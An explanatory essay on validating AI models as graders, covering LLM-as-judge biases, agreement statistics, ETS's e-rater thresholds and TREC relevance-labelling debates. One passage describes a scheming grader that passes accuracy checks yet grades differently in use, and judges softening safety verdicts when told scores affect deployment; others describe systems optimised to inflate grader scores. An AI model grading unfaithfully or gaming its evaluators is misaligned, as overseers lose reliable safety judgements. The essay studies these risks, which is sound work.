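# When a model can be trusted to grade other models

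## What it means for a model to grade other models

A grader is an AI model that scores, ranks or approves the output of another model or of a person. Researchers also call it a judge or an autograder, or use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" when the grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People used to do most of the grading when open-ended work had no answer key. They compared summaries, marked essays and read code before it went live. But people are slow and expensive, and models now produce far more text and code than their developers can read, so developers have been giving grading to models as well. Each time, someone has to decide whether to promote a model to grading that people, or another trusted grader, did before, and it is hard to know what evidence should support that decision.

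To set up a model as a grader, a developer only has to write a prompt containing the question, the answers and instructions for judging, then read the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge two assistants' answers impartially. They told it to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers, and to give a short explanation followed by A, B, or C for a tie. One question asked for the total price of five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. Assistant A answered 115 dollars and Assistant B answered 295. GPT-4 correctly set out the sum as 100 plus 90 plus 90, but gave the total as 295 instead of 280 and chose B.

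The correct total is 280, so both answers were wrong. GPT-4 got 280 when asked the question on its own. Yet with the same grading prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, which covered ten maths questions with the answers shown in both orders. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced that to 6, and showing it a solution it had written earlier without seeing the two answers reduced it to 3. Current models get sums like this one right. But a model that can do a task may still grade it badly, so testing whether it can do the task isn't enough to show that it can grade it.

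A grader can compare two answers, score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or use a rubric, a list of scoring levels with criteria for each. Single scores require fewer judgments when many models are being compared, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but they tend to shift more when the developer changes the grading model.

### Four jobs, in rising order of consequence

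The least consequential job is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. Grading mistakes here make the scores wrong and can mislead developers about how models compare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model that is right half the time therefore scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The errors cancel only at a true accuracy of 75%. Models below that level score too high and models above it score too low, so the 45-point gap between the two models shrinks to 27 points.

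At the next level, the grader supplies a training reward, a score that training pushes another model to raise. The grader's mistakes then end up in that model's behaviour. The grader is often a reward model, which developers train to predict preferences, typically people's choices between two answers. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for graders, treats reward models differently from pairwise judges because a pairwise judge is given both answers together, while a reward model scores each one alone and the higher score wins. Evaluation and training overlap in practice, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes LLM judges as a practical tool for both evaluation and preference-based training.

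The next step is to have models review work before anyone uses it, which is already common in programming. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. The AI company Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on nearly every code change its staff make. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though approving a change is "still a human call". Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe looking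 for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or of changes the team has to undo. This is a sort of promotion test, and a sensible one for bugs that show up quickly, but it will miss a flaw that sits unnoticed for a year.

The most consequential job a grader can have is to certify another model as safe. Automated judges already do part of this job by scoring many safety benchmarks. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) warns that if anything besides the text being judged sways these judges, systems they certify as safe may not be. In the extreme case, a handoff, people rely on an AI system's judgement about its successors because they can no longer check that judgement effectively.

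### Agreement, kappa and validity

To check a grader, evaluators compare its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they take as correct. Gold labels come from experts or from something verifiable, such as the answer to a sum. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing, asks in its *Best Practice* guidance for this comparison on a representative sample whenever an LLM does the scoring. Experts disagree among themselves, so the usual standard is human agreement, which is how often qualified people agree with each other on the same items. A grader that matches experts 80% of the time is doing badly if the experts match each other 98% of the time, but about as well as can be expected if they match each other only 80% of the time.

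Raw agreement goes wrong when most of the answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose experts have marked 100 answers, 90 good and 10 bad, and a grader passes everything. It agrees with the experts 90% of the time and catches none of the bad answers. Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the grader and the experts actually agreed, and p_e is how often they would agree by luck alone, given the share of answers that each of them passes. The experts pass 90% and the grader passes 100%, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.9 × 1 = 90% of the time and both would fail one 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time. p_e is therefore 0.90, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

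Real graders come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, five of them newly for this study, which took about 200 hours. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, missing most of it lowers overall accuracy only slightly. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.24, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

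A grader can be reliable, giving the same verdict each time, without being valid, giving the right one. A grader that always picks whichever answer comes first is perfectly reliable but not valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found a milder version of this problem. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet when it saw every pair in both orders, it favored one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

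Agreement among several graders is no safer as a sign of validity. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three people and three LLM judges score how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness must come from the human scores, since the average of three people who hardly agree is a poor target. But the judges plainly agreed on something that the people were not measuring.

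### How GPT-4 became a standard grader

Using a general-purpose chatbot as a judge spread quickly after a June 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from creative writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the pairs too. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. These results were a strong argument for developers who had been paying for human votes, and other widely used benchmarks soon adopted the method.

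Zheng and colleagues also documented biases in their judge. One was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it chose whichever came first. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, chose whichever came first in 75% of cases. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. Another was length bias. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9%. To counter position bias, they had the model judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times, a simple remedy that remains common.

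The length of an answer seems to matter much less than it did three years earlier, at least in plain comparisons. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used a single prompt template. Position bias had nearly vanished in some models but remained large in others. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers 12 kinds of bias, finds even strong judges susceptible to several of them.

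Raw agreement has hardly changed. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched human votes 79% to 85% of the time, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between the two measures, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three possible verdicts and their assumed chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and trouble with ties probably explains much of the rest. By the same rough calculation, the human voters of 2023, who agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties counted, would have a kappa of about 0.45. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 may therefore be close to the maximum these labels allow.

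The human labels may not deserve that much trust. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. They argue that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and must change when a small edit does. Judges that scored well on the first test (0.945) scored only 0.319 on the second.

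### Four questions for any grader

Matching people on MT-Bench was enough to promote GPT-4 to the lowest rung of the ladder. Higher up, more can go wrong, and four questions cover most of it:

1. Is the grader accurate?
2. Are its errors independent of those of the models it grades?
3. Does it stay accurate when others optimise against it?
4. Is it trying to grade faithfully?

A model's accuracy as a judge has to be shown on the task it will grade. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

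Independence matters because a reviewer is meant to catch what the author missed. If an author gets 10% of items wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors at random, 1% of items go out wrong. If the reviewer misses every error the author makes, 10% go out wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Adding judges may therefore help little. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of all 14 judges, it caught 19% of the invalid feedback. A model that grades its own answers may also show self-preference, scoring them higher than they deserve.

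Optimising a model against a grader is a problem because a grader that is accurate on ordinary answers may score unusual ones too highly. The 2023 study contains an early hint of this. Training a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Much of the gain was probably in style, which people like too, and the training was not designed to raise GPT-4's scores. A training run that uses a grader's scores as its reward optimises only for those scores, and later graders that learn from them can pick up the same errors.

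A model that is able to grade well may still be unfaithful, meaning that something other than the quality of the answer determines its verdicts. The worst case is scheming, where a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such a grader could do well on every accuracy check and then grade differently in actual use. Much milder causes are also possible. Gupta and colleagues had three open-weight models judge the same 1,520 responses under four prompts, which differed only in a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model under evaluation. When the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe, compared with 33.1% when there was no such sentence. Most of the other shifts were smaller, and some went in the opposite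 direction. The researchers suspect that the judges picked up a habit of avoiding conflict in training. They searched the DeepSeek judge's written reasoning across 4,560 judgements and found no mention of the consequences.

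## Essay marking: the numerical thresholds used by a testing company

Long before chatbots existed, exam companies had to decide whether a program was accurate enough to grade people. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the TOEFL, a test of English. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, each of whom wrote two essays. ETS used to have two trained people mark every essay from 1 to 6, and a third stepped in if the two marks differed by more than a point. In 2008, ETS gave part of this work to its own program, e-rater.

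*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, describes e-rater, a program that predicts the mark a person would give an essay. E-rater measures 11 features of the essay. Nine concern the quality of the writing, such as grammar and organisation, and two concern vocabulary specific to the topic. ETS sets the weight of each feature by regression on essays that people have marked.

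### The four thresholds

Three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, wrote guidelines for using such programs alongside human markers in high-stakes tests. Williamson also helped to evaluate e-rater for the GRE, where ETS applied these limits:

| Check | Limit | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa with human marks (and correlation) | At least 0.70 | Marks that are mostly error |
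| Loss compared with human–human agreement | At most 0.10 | A program that reaches 0.70 but is clearly worse than a second person |
| Difference in mean mark | At most 0.15 standard deviations | Marks that rank essays well but run too high or too low |
| Difference in mean mark within a subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations | A bias for or against one group that disappears in the overall average |

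Quadratic-weighted kappa is a version of kappa for marks on a scale. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether the two marks are one point apart or four. The weighted version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two markers' marks for the same essays, and D_e is the average squared difference that pairing their marks at random would give. Suppose a person gives five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program gives them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The program is one point off twice, so D_o is 2/5, or 0.4. D_e is 2.8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.8 = 0.86. A second program gives the same essays 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1. It also matches the person on three of the five essays, and ordinary kappa is 0.5 for both programs. But the second program swaps the person's highest and lowest marks, which raises D_o to 6.4. Its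 D_e is 4, so its weighted kappa is −0.6.

The 0.70 threshold is a convention. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains it as the point where the program accounts for roughly half the variance in the marks, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. On its own, it is a lenient test. A program that added one point to each of the person's five marks would correlate perfectly with them and have a weighted kappa of 0.8, but its mean would be 0.71 standard deviations too high, nearly five times the limit.

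The limit on lost agreement roughly resembles a non-inferiority test, which checks that a replacement is worse than the original by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. E-rater often agreed with a human marker more closely than a second human did. On one type of GRE essay, in which candidates discuss an issue, two human markers correlated at 0.74, while e-rater correlated with a human marker at about 0.8. Each human mark contains some random error, and comparing two people counts that error twice, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that e-rater judged writing better than people did. A program that perfectly predicted the average of a very large number of markers would correlate with any one of them at √0.74, or 0.86. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to derive two ceilings on weighted kappa for each set of essays,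 based on how consistently people marked them.

### How e-rater did

*Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) tested several versions of the program using more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, each with two human marks. Overall, e-rater passed easily, with mean marks within 0.02 standard deviations of the human ones. But for the essays that criticise an argument, a single general-purpose version failed the 0.70 threshold on 13 of 139 questions and exceeded the limit on the difference in mean marks on 37. The researchers recommended fitting a separate version to each argument question.

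Because of the subgroup results, ETS decided to use e-rater only to check human marks. On the overall figures alone, ETS could have let e-rater's marks count towards GRE results. E-rater marked issue essays from mainland China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than people did, six times the limit, and argument essays by African American candidates up to 0.18 lower. The gap for mainland China did not appear in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan. Later ETS research suggested that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and gave too much credit for length.

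### From checking a mark to giving it

On the GRE, one person marks the essay and e-rater marks it separately. If the two marks are within half a point of each other, ETS uses the human mark. If not, a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. E-rater's mark is never part of the final score, so if it is too high, the usual result is an unnecessary second reading. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human marker under this system.

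An earlier ETS study tested how much accuracy such a check would preserve. It used the marks of 5,950 people from one sitting of the writing test to predict their total from a second sitting, which was based on at least four human readings. The prediction was within half a point 76.6% of the time when two people marked each essay, 72.9% with one person, and 75.5% with one person plus the e-rater check, so the check recovered about 70% of the accuracy gained from a second person.

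A program can also contribute to the mark. ETS combines e-rater's marks with human ones on the TOEFL, which Zhang describes as a way to balance the program's consistency with a person's grasp of the argument. A program can even mark alone. When Zhang wrote, ETS allowed this on its TOEFL practice service, where little depended on the result. Before a program marked high-stakes exams alone, she wanted a scoring method that outsiders could inspect, broad evidence of validity, and a system that would catch bad marks before ETS reported them.

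By 2021 ETS had become less attached to fixed numbers. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) treats thresholds as checkpoints within a wider judgement and asks for stricter ones when the stakes are higher. It leans on another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / var(T)

M is the program's mark and T is the "true" human mark, the average that a very large number of markers would give. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the program predicts no better than giving every essay the average mark. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question where the program had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of only 0.01, but a PRMSE of 0.25.

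ETS suggests a PRMSE of about 0.95 for a program that directly replaces a human marker while the rest of the exam stays the same. A program that marks alone, with the exam's scale built around its marks, may not need to match human markers as closely, provided there is other evidence that it measures the right skill. That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the other evidence. Such a program also needs a separate way to spot strange answers, because no person will read them.

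### Fluent nonsense

ETS tried to fool e-rater before using it on the GRE. ETS told 27 people, from undergraduates to linguistics professors, how the program worked and invited them to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. One repeated several paragraphs 37 times and got the top mark from e-rater but the lowest from human readers. Across all the trick essays, e-rater's score was within a point of a human reader's about 65% of the time, compared with 93% on ordinary essays in a companion study. Human readers' scores for the trick essays were within a point of each other 92% of the time. ETS then added filters that send repetitive essays to human readers.

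Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, built the BABEL Generator, a program that writes gibberish essays. Engadget (2014) reported that it could produce an essay in under two seconds that scored 90% or better on automated tests. One sample sentence read: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that its essays scored highly on every marking program he tried, including e-rater. He explains that these programs measure numerical stand-ins for good writing. A student can learn to put the stand-ins into any essay, however incoherent.

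ETS had already conceded that clever nonsense could fool the program, but said that a person also reads the essay and would notice. Its researchers later built a detector. *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes their patented way to train a classifier on computer-generated nonsense and good-faith essays to tell them apart. Perelman argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that this solves a problem nobody has, because BABEL was a research tool that no student could use in the exam.

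He is right that detecting BABEL's output does little about students who have learned to pad a weak argument with long words. ETS's point about the human reader is stronger, at least for the GRE. NEPC, a US education policy centre, published a critique claiming that e-rater provides half the final score, but under the check system that ETS describes, it provides none. ETS's defence is weaker where the program's mark counts towards the score, and it fails where the program marks alone.

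Using human marks as the gold label also poses a problem. Adding the two topic-vocabulary features raised e-rater's correlation with human marks only from 0.79 to 0.80 on issue essays, and from 0.76 to 0.79 on argument essays. ETS researchers concluded from these small gains that the human markers had given content little weight. That conclusion is shaky, because two vocabulary features measure content only crudely. But if it is even partly true, a program could agree closely with people while ignoring what an essay says.

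Essay markers can be tested by comparing their exam marks with marks for writing done outside the exam. In a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, one person's exam marks correlated at 0.31 with trained raters' marks for the students' coursework. Marks from an early version of e-rater, an automated marker, correlated at 0.24. Combining one person's marks with e-rater's gave a correlation of 0.33, while combining two people's marks gave 0.38. By that measure, e-rater was useful alongside a human marker but a poor replacement for one.

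### Language models as exam markers

Large language models can also judge whether an answer is correct, which e-rater was not built to do. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared four of them with three instructors on 1,200 answers from computer engineering students. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro with a rubric, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.888 with the instructors, on a scale much like that of weighted kappa. Its marks were almost unbiased on average. Agreement fell as the tasks moved from looking up information to advanced system management.

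Many current models would fail ETS's limit on differences in mean marks if they replaced one another as graders. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same projects. The graders other than Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which was erratic, gave marks that correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an average mark of 58%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 81%. Marks between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so this 23-point gap is at least 0.46 standard deviations, three times ETS's limit.

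In most recent work on exams, the model marks every answer, but only the marks that seem reliable are accepted, and people mark the rest. It is hard to tell which marks are reliable before the correct mark is known. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) had three models mark each answer 20 times and flagged answers that got different marks from the same model. This method detects inconsistent marking but misses errors that a model makes every time.

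*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) sends every low mark to a person and considers only high marks for automatic acceptance, because there is evidence that AI graders mark correct work wrong more often than the reverse. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares each mark with what a statistical model predicts for that part of the exam and sends marks that differ too much to a person. This filter will miss a wrong mark that matches the prediction. Stricter settings left more work for people, and one version of the filter improved the quality of the marks only marginally.

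Another approach is to require several models to agree. *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, the software company Netresearch's summary of its own research, describes a test of eight language models on 1,056 short answers from an undergraduate course on Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A single model, grading only when its confidence was high, graded 80.0% of the answers and matched the human label on 94.0% of those. Requiring all eight models to agree raised the match rate to 97.8% but reduced the share of answers graded to 61.0%.

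The single model would decide the marks for about 845 answers and contradict the human label on about 51. The unanimous group would decide about 644 and contradict the label on about 14. To avoid those 37 disagreements, people would have to mark about 200 more answers. That seems a good trade for a final exam, but it may not be for weekly homework. In each of the 14 remaining disagreements, either the human label is wrong or all eight models made the same mistake.

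These results may not carry over to another exam. Netresearch found that rewording the prompt could shift the balance between passing wrong answers and failing right ones, and it advises rechecking the system after every such change. In its entry to a 2026 competition on marking German science and maths answers, combining models helped on familiar types of question, but the largest single model did better on new ones. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A university would therefore need to repeat the comparison on its own students' work, with the model and prompt it plans to use, before relying on a published agreement figure.

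## Search-engine evaluation: the dispute over replacing human assessors

Researchers who compare search engines can tolerate many wrong relevance labels, as long as the labels still rank the better engine higher. That makes labelling seem like an easy job to give to a model, and search researchers have been arguing since 2023 about whether they should.

The argument centres on TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST, describes the procedure in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Each contest, or track, gives every team the same documents and search needs, called topics. A team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and TREC calls the full set of lists a run. NIST pools the top documents from all the runs, and the person who wrote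 the topic reads the pool and decides which are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Each run then gets a score on each topic for how high it ranked the relevant documents, and its average score over all topics determines its place among the runs.

Labelling for one track typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. Other researchers reuse the labels to test systems built after the labelling.

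Assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but a 1998 study that Soboroff cites found that their disagreements hardly affect the ranking of search systems. So researchers usually test whether a model can replace assessors by checking whether its labels rank the systems as human labels do, rather than whether the labels match on individual documents.

### The case for UMBRELA

In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released a free toolkit that reproduces a grader built at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The toolkit gives a language model a topic and a passage and asks it to grade the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They first tested it on TREC data from 2019 to 2023, which the model might have seen in training. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents and writes an answer from them, was a better test because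 its topics were new.

In that track's search task, 19 teams submitted 77 runs covering 301 topics, and NIST's assessors labelled passages for 27 of the topics by hand. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page also lists labelling conditions in which assessors worked with the model. In some, they saw only passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, and in some they also saw its grade.

The ranking from UMBRELA's labels alone correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from fully human labels. Combining UMBRELA with human assessors did not bring the ranking any closer to the human one. UMBRELA's developers concluded that its labels could replace human ones in contests like TREC, and that paying people to check them had no obvious benefit.

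### How a high correlation can hide the wrong winner

The figure of 0.89 is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

τ = (a − d) / (a + d)

Here a is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and d is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Suppose human labels rank four systems W, X, Y, Z, which makes six pairs. If a model's labels rank them X, W, Y, Z, five pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The order W, X, Z, Y also gives 0.67, even though it only swaps the two worst systems, while the first ranking puts the wrong system first.

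Adding more systems makes ranking mistakes among the top systems even harder to see. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the 2024 results using 75 systems, which make 2,775 pairs. Reversing the order of the top five would change only 10 pairs and leave tau at 0.99, and reversing the top 20 would leave it at 0.86.

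The real rankings agreed better than that, but they differed at the top. Among the 20 systems that people rated best, tau was 0.51, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders. The system UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under human labels, and the system ranked first under human labels came sixth under UMBRELA. This matters because a researcher who claims an advance has to beat the best existing systems.

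Some of this drop is expected. The best systems have similar scores, and with 27 topics chance alone will reorder some of them, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. They do not report how a second team of assessors would have ranked the same 20 systems, so we have no figure for human agreement to compare with the 0.51.

### The grader as a ceiling

Soboroff objects to model-written labels however well they correlate with human ones. These evaluations score a system by how closely it matches an answer key, so a system that reproduces the key gets the best possible score, and one that finds a relevant document missing from the key loses credit. The evaluation therefore can't measure performance better than that of whoever wrote the key. With human assessors, that limit is human performance, which TREC has always treated as the goal. If a model writes the key, a better model released a year later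 will score below the model that wrote it.

He had seen something similar in 2001, when he replaced the assessors' labels with random picks from the pool and the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that his method had in effect measured popularity, so the best systems scored poorly for finding documents that the others had missed.

But a limit on scores does not by itself put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a key judges 90% of documents correctly and its errors are unrelated to those of the systems. A system that judges 95% correctly will match the key on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of documents, while one that judges 90% correctly will match it on 82%. The better system still ranks higher, even though it is more accurate than the key. But a third system that copies the key shares all its errors, so it scores 100% and ranks first despite judging only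 90% of documents correctly.

The ceiling is therefore most harmful when contestants share the grader's mistakes. Soboroff expects them to, since developers build search systems from the same language models that would write the answer key. He allows an exception for a grader that has more information about relevance than the contestants do, for example because it was trained on human labels for the same topics.

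### Circularity

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which Clarke and Dietz co-wrote, had already raised this worry. It calls the problem circularity, because a model that can label documents for an evaluation can also rank them inside a search engine. In the paper's experiment, relabelling a 2021 track with GPT-3.5 gave a tau of 0.86, almost as high as UMBRELA's, but the paper still advised against replacing people.

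The 2024 track included a run designed to exploit the problem. A team from the University of Waterloo, where Clarke works, pooled the top 20 documents from 15 ordinary searches. GPT-4o graded them, then compared the best ones in pairs, and the team ranked the documents by the results. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human labels, even though the team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's.

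Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by reordering each run using UMBRELA's grades and scoring it with those same grades. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it fell to −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order from the human ranking. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

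The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the −0.40, because the human scores of the top dozen systems differ by only 0.04, which makes their order nearly random. The simulation is also a worst case, since real contestants would not have the exact grades used to score them. But reordering the documents consistently improved the runs under human labels too, so an honest team would have a good reason to add the grader to its system and would spoil the evaluation without meaning to.

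Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured the same effect in written reports. For each of 19 report requests, human assessors had written 10 to 20 "nuggets", questions and answers about facts a good report should include. Auto-ARGUE, a judge built on Meta's Llama 3.3, counted how many nuggets each report covered and checked whether the report's sources supported its claims. The researchers built a report writer called Crucible and gave it increasing amounts of inside information about the evaluation. Dropping sentences that failed the judge's citation check raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. Giving Crucible the nuggets raised coverage by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

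No contestant should have all the nuggets, but Crucible guessed some without help, including how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. It is less clear how much of the improvement was real. Human assessors did not grade these reports. The researchers compared two and could not agree which contained more relevant facts, though one researcher found the citations in the optimised version more faithful. In TREC 2025, the citation check raised Crucible's score from 0.83 to 0.99 under a model judge. Human assessors on another track gave versions of the system scores between 0.59 and 0.80, but they graded different reports, so the gap is only a rough guide to the inflation.

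### Replies, and what TREC did in 2025

One reply, which appears in *Perspectives* itself, is that it shouldn't matter who made a label if nobody can tell a model's from a person's. Clarke and Dietz answer that only people can say what is useful to people. Their simulation is a better answer, because it shows that a model's labels can closely match human ones on one year's systems and stop matching once developers build the grader into the next year's systems.

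Another, practical reply in *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) is that many people would rather have a weak, cheap signal than none. Soboroff accepts model labels as noisy training data but not for rigorous evaluation. Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping the nuggets hidden, using several prompts, and judging with a model that contestants have not used.

TREC's organisers have been giving models some of the assessment work. The 2025 Million LLM track tested systems that predict which of many language models can answer a question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST's assessors were supposed to label the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded the models' responses against them.

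A mistake in sending out work led a model to do some of the labelling for RAGTIME, a track for reports based on news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) says the track needed 25,032 judgements on whether a source supported a sentence, and GPT-5 Mini made the 7,961 that were left undone. When tested on 1,000 human judgements, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. If half of those sentences were supported, its kappa was about 0.63, below the 0.70 that ETS required of its essay marker. People may not have done much better, because the organisers found similar agreement when they themselves checked a small sample of the human judgements.

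### The Auto-Judge track

Dietz and others proposed TREC Auto-Judge, a track to test automated judges, with Clarke as an adviser. Organisers would collect runs from other tracks, remove the teams' names and give the runs to anyone who has built a judge. The judges would have to rank the systems before NIST releases its human labels, so no model could have seen the labels in training.

A pilot began in November 2025, using runs from that year's tracks. Farzi and colleagues tested simple judges built on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a baseline with no language model that mostly counted matching words. The table gives Kendall's tau against each track's official ranking, followed by a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems.

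| Track | No language model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN (reports on whether news is trustworthy) | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| RAG (answers with citations) | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| RAGTIME (nugget coverage) | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.44 |

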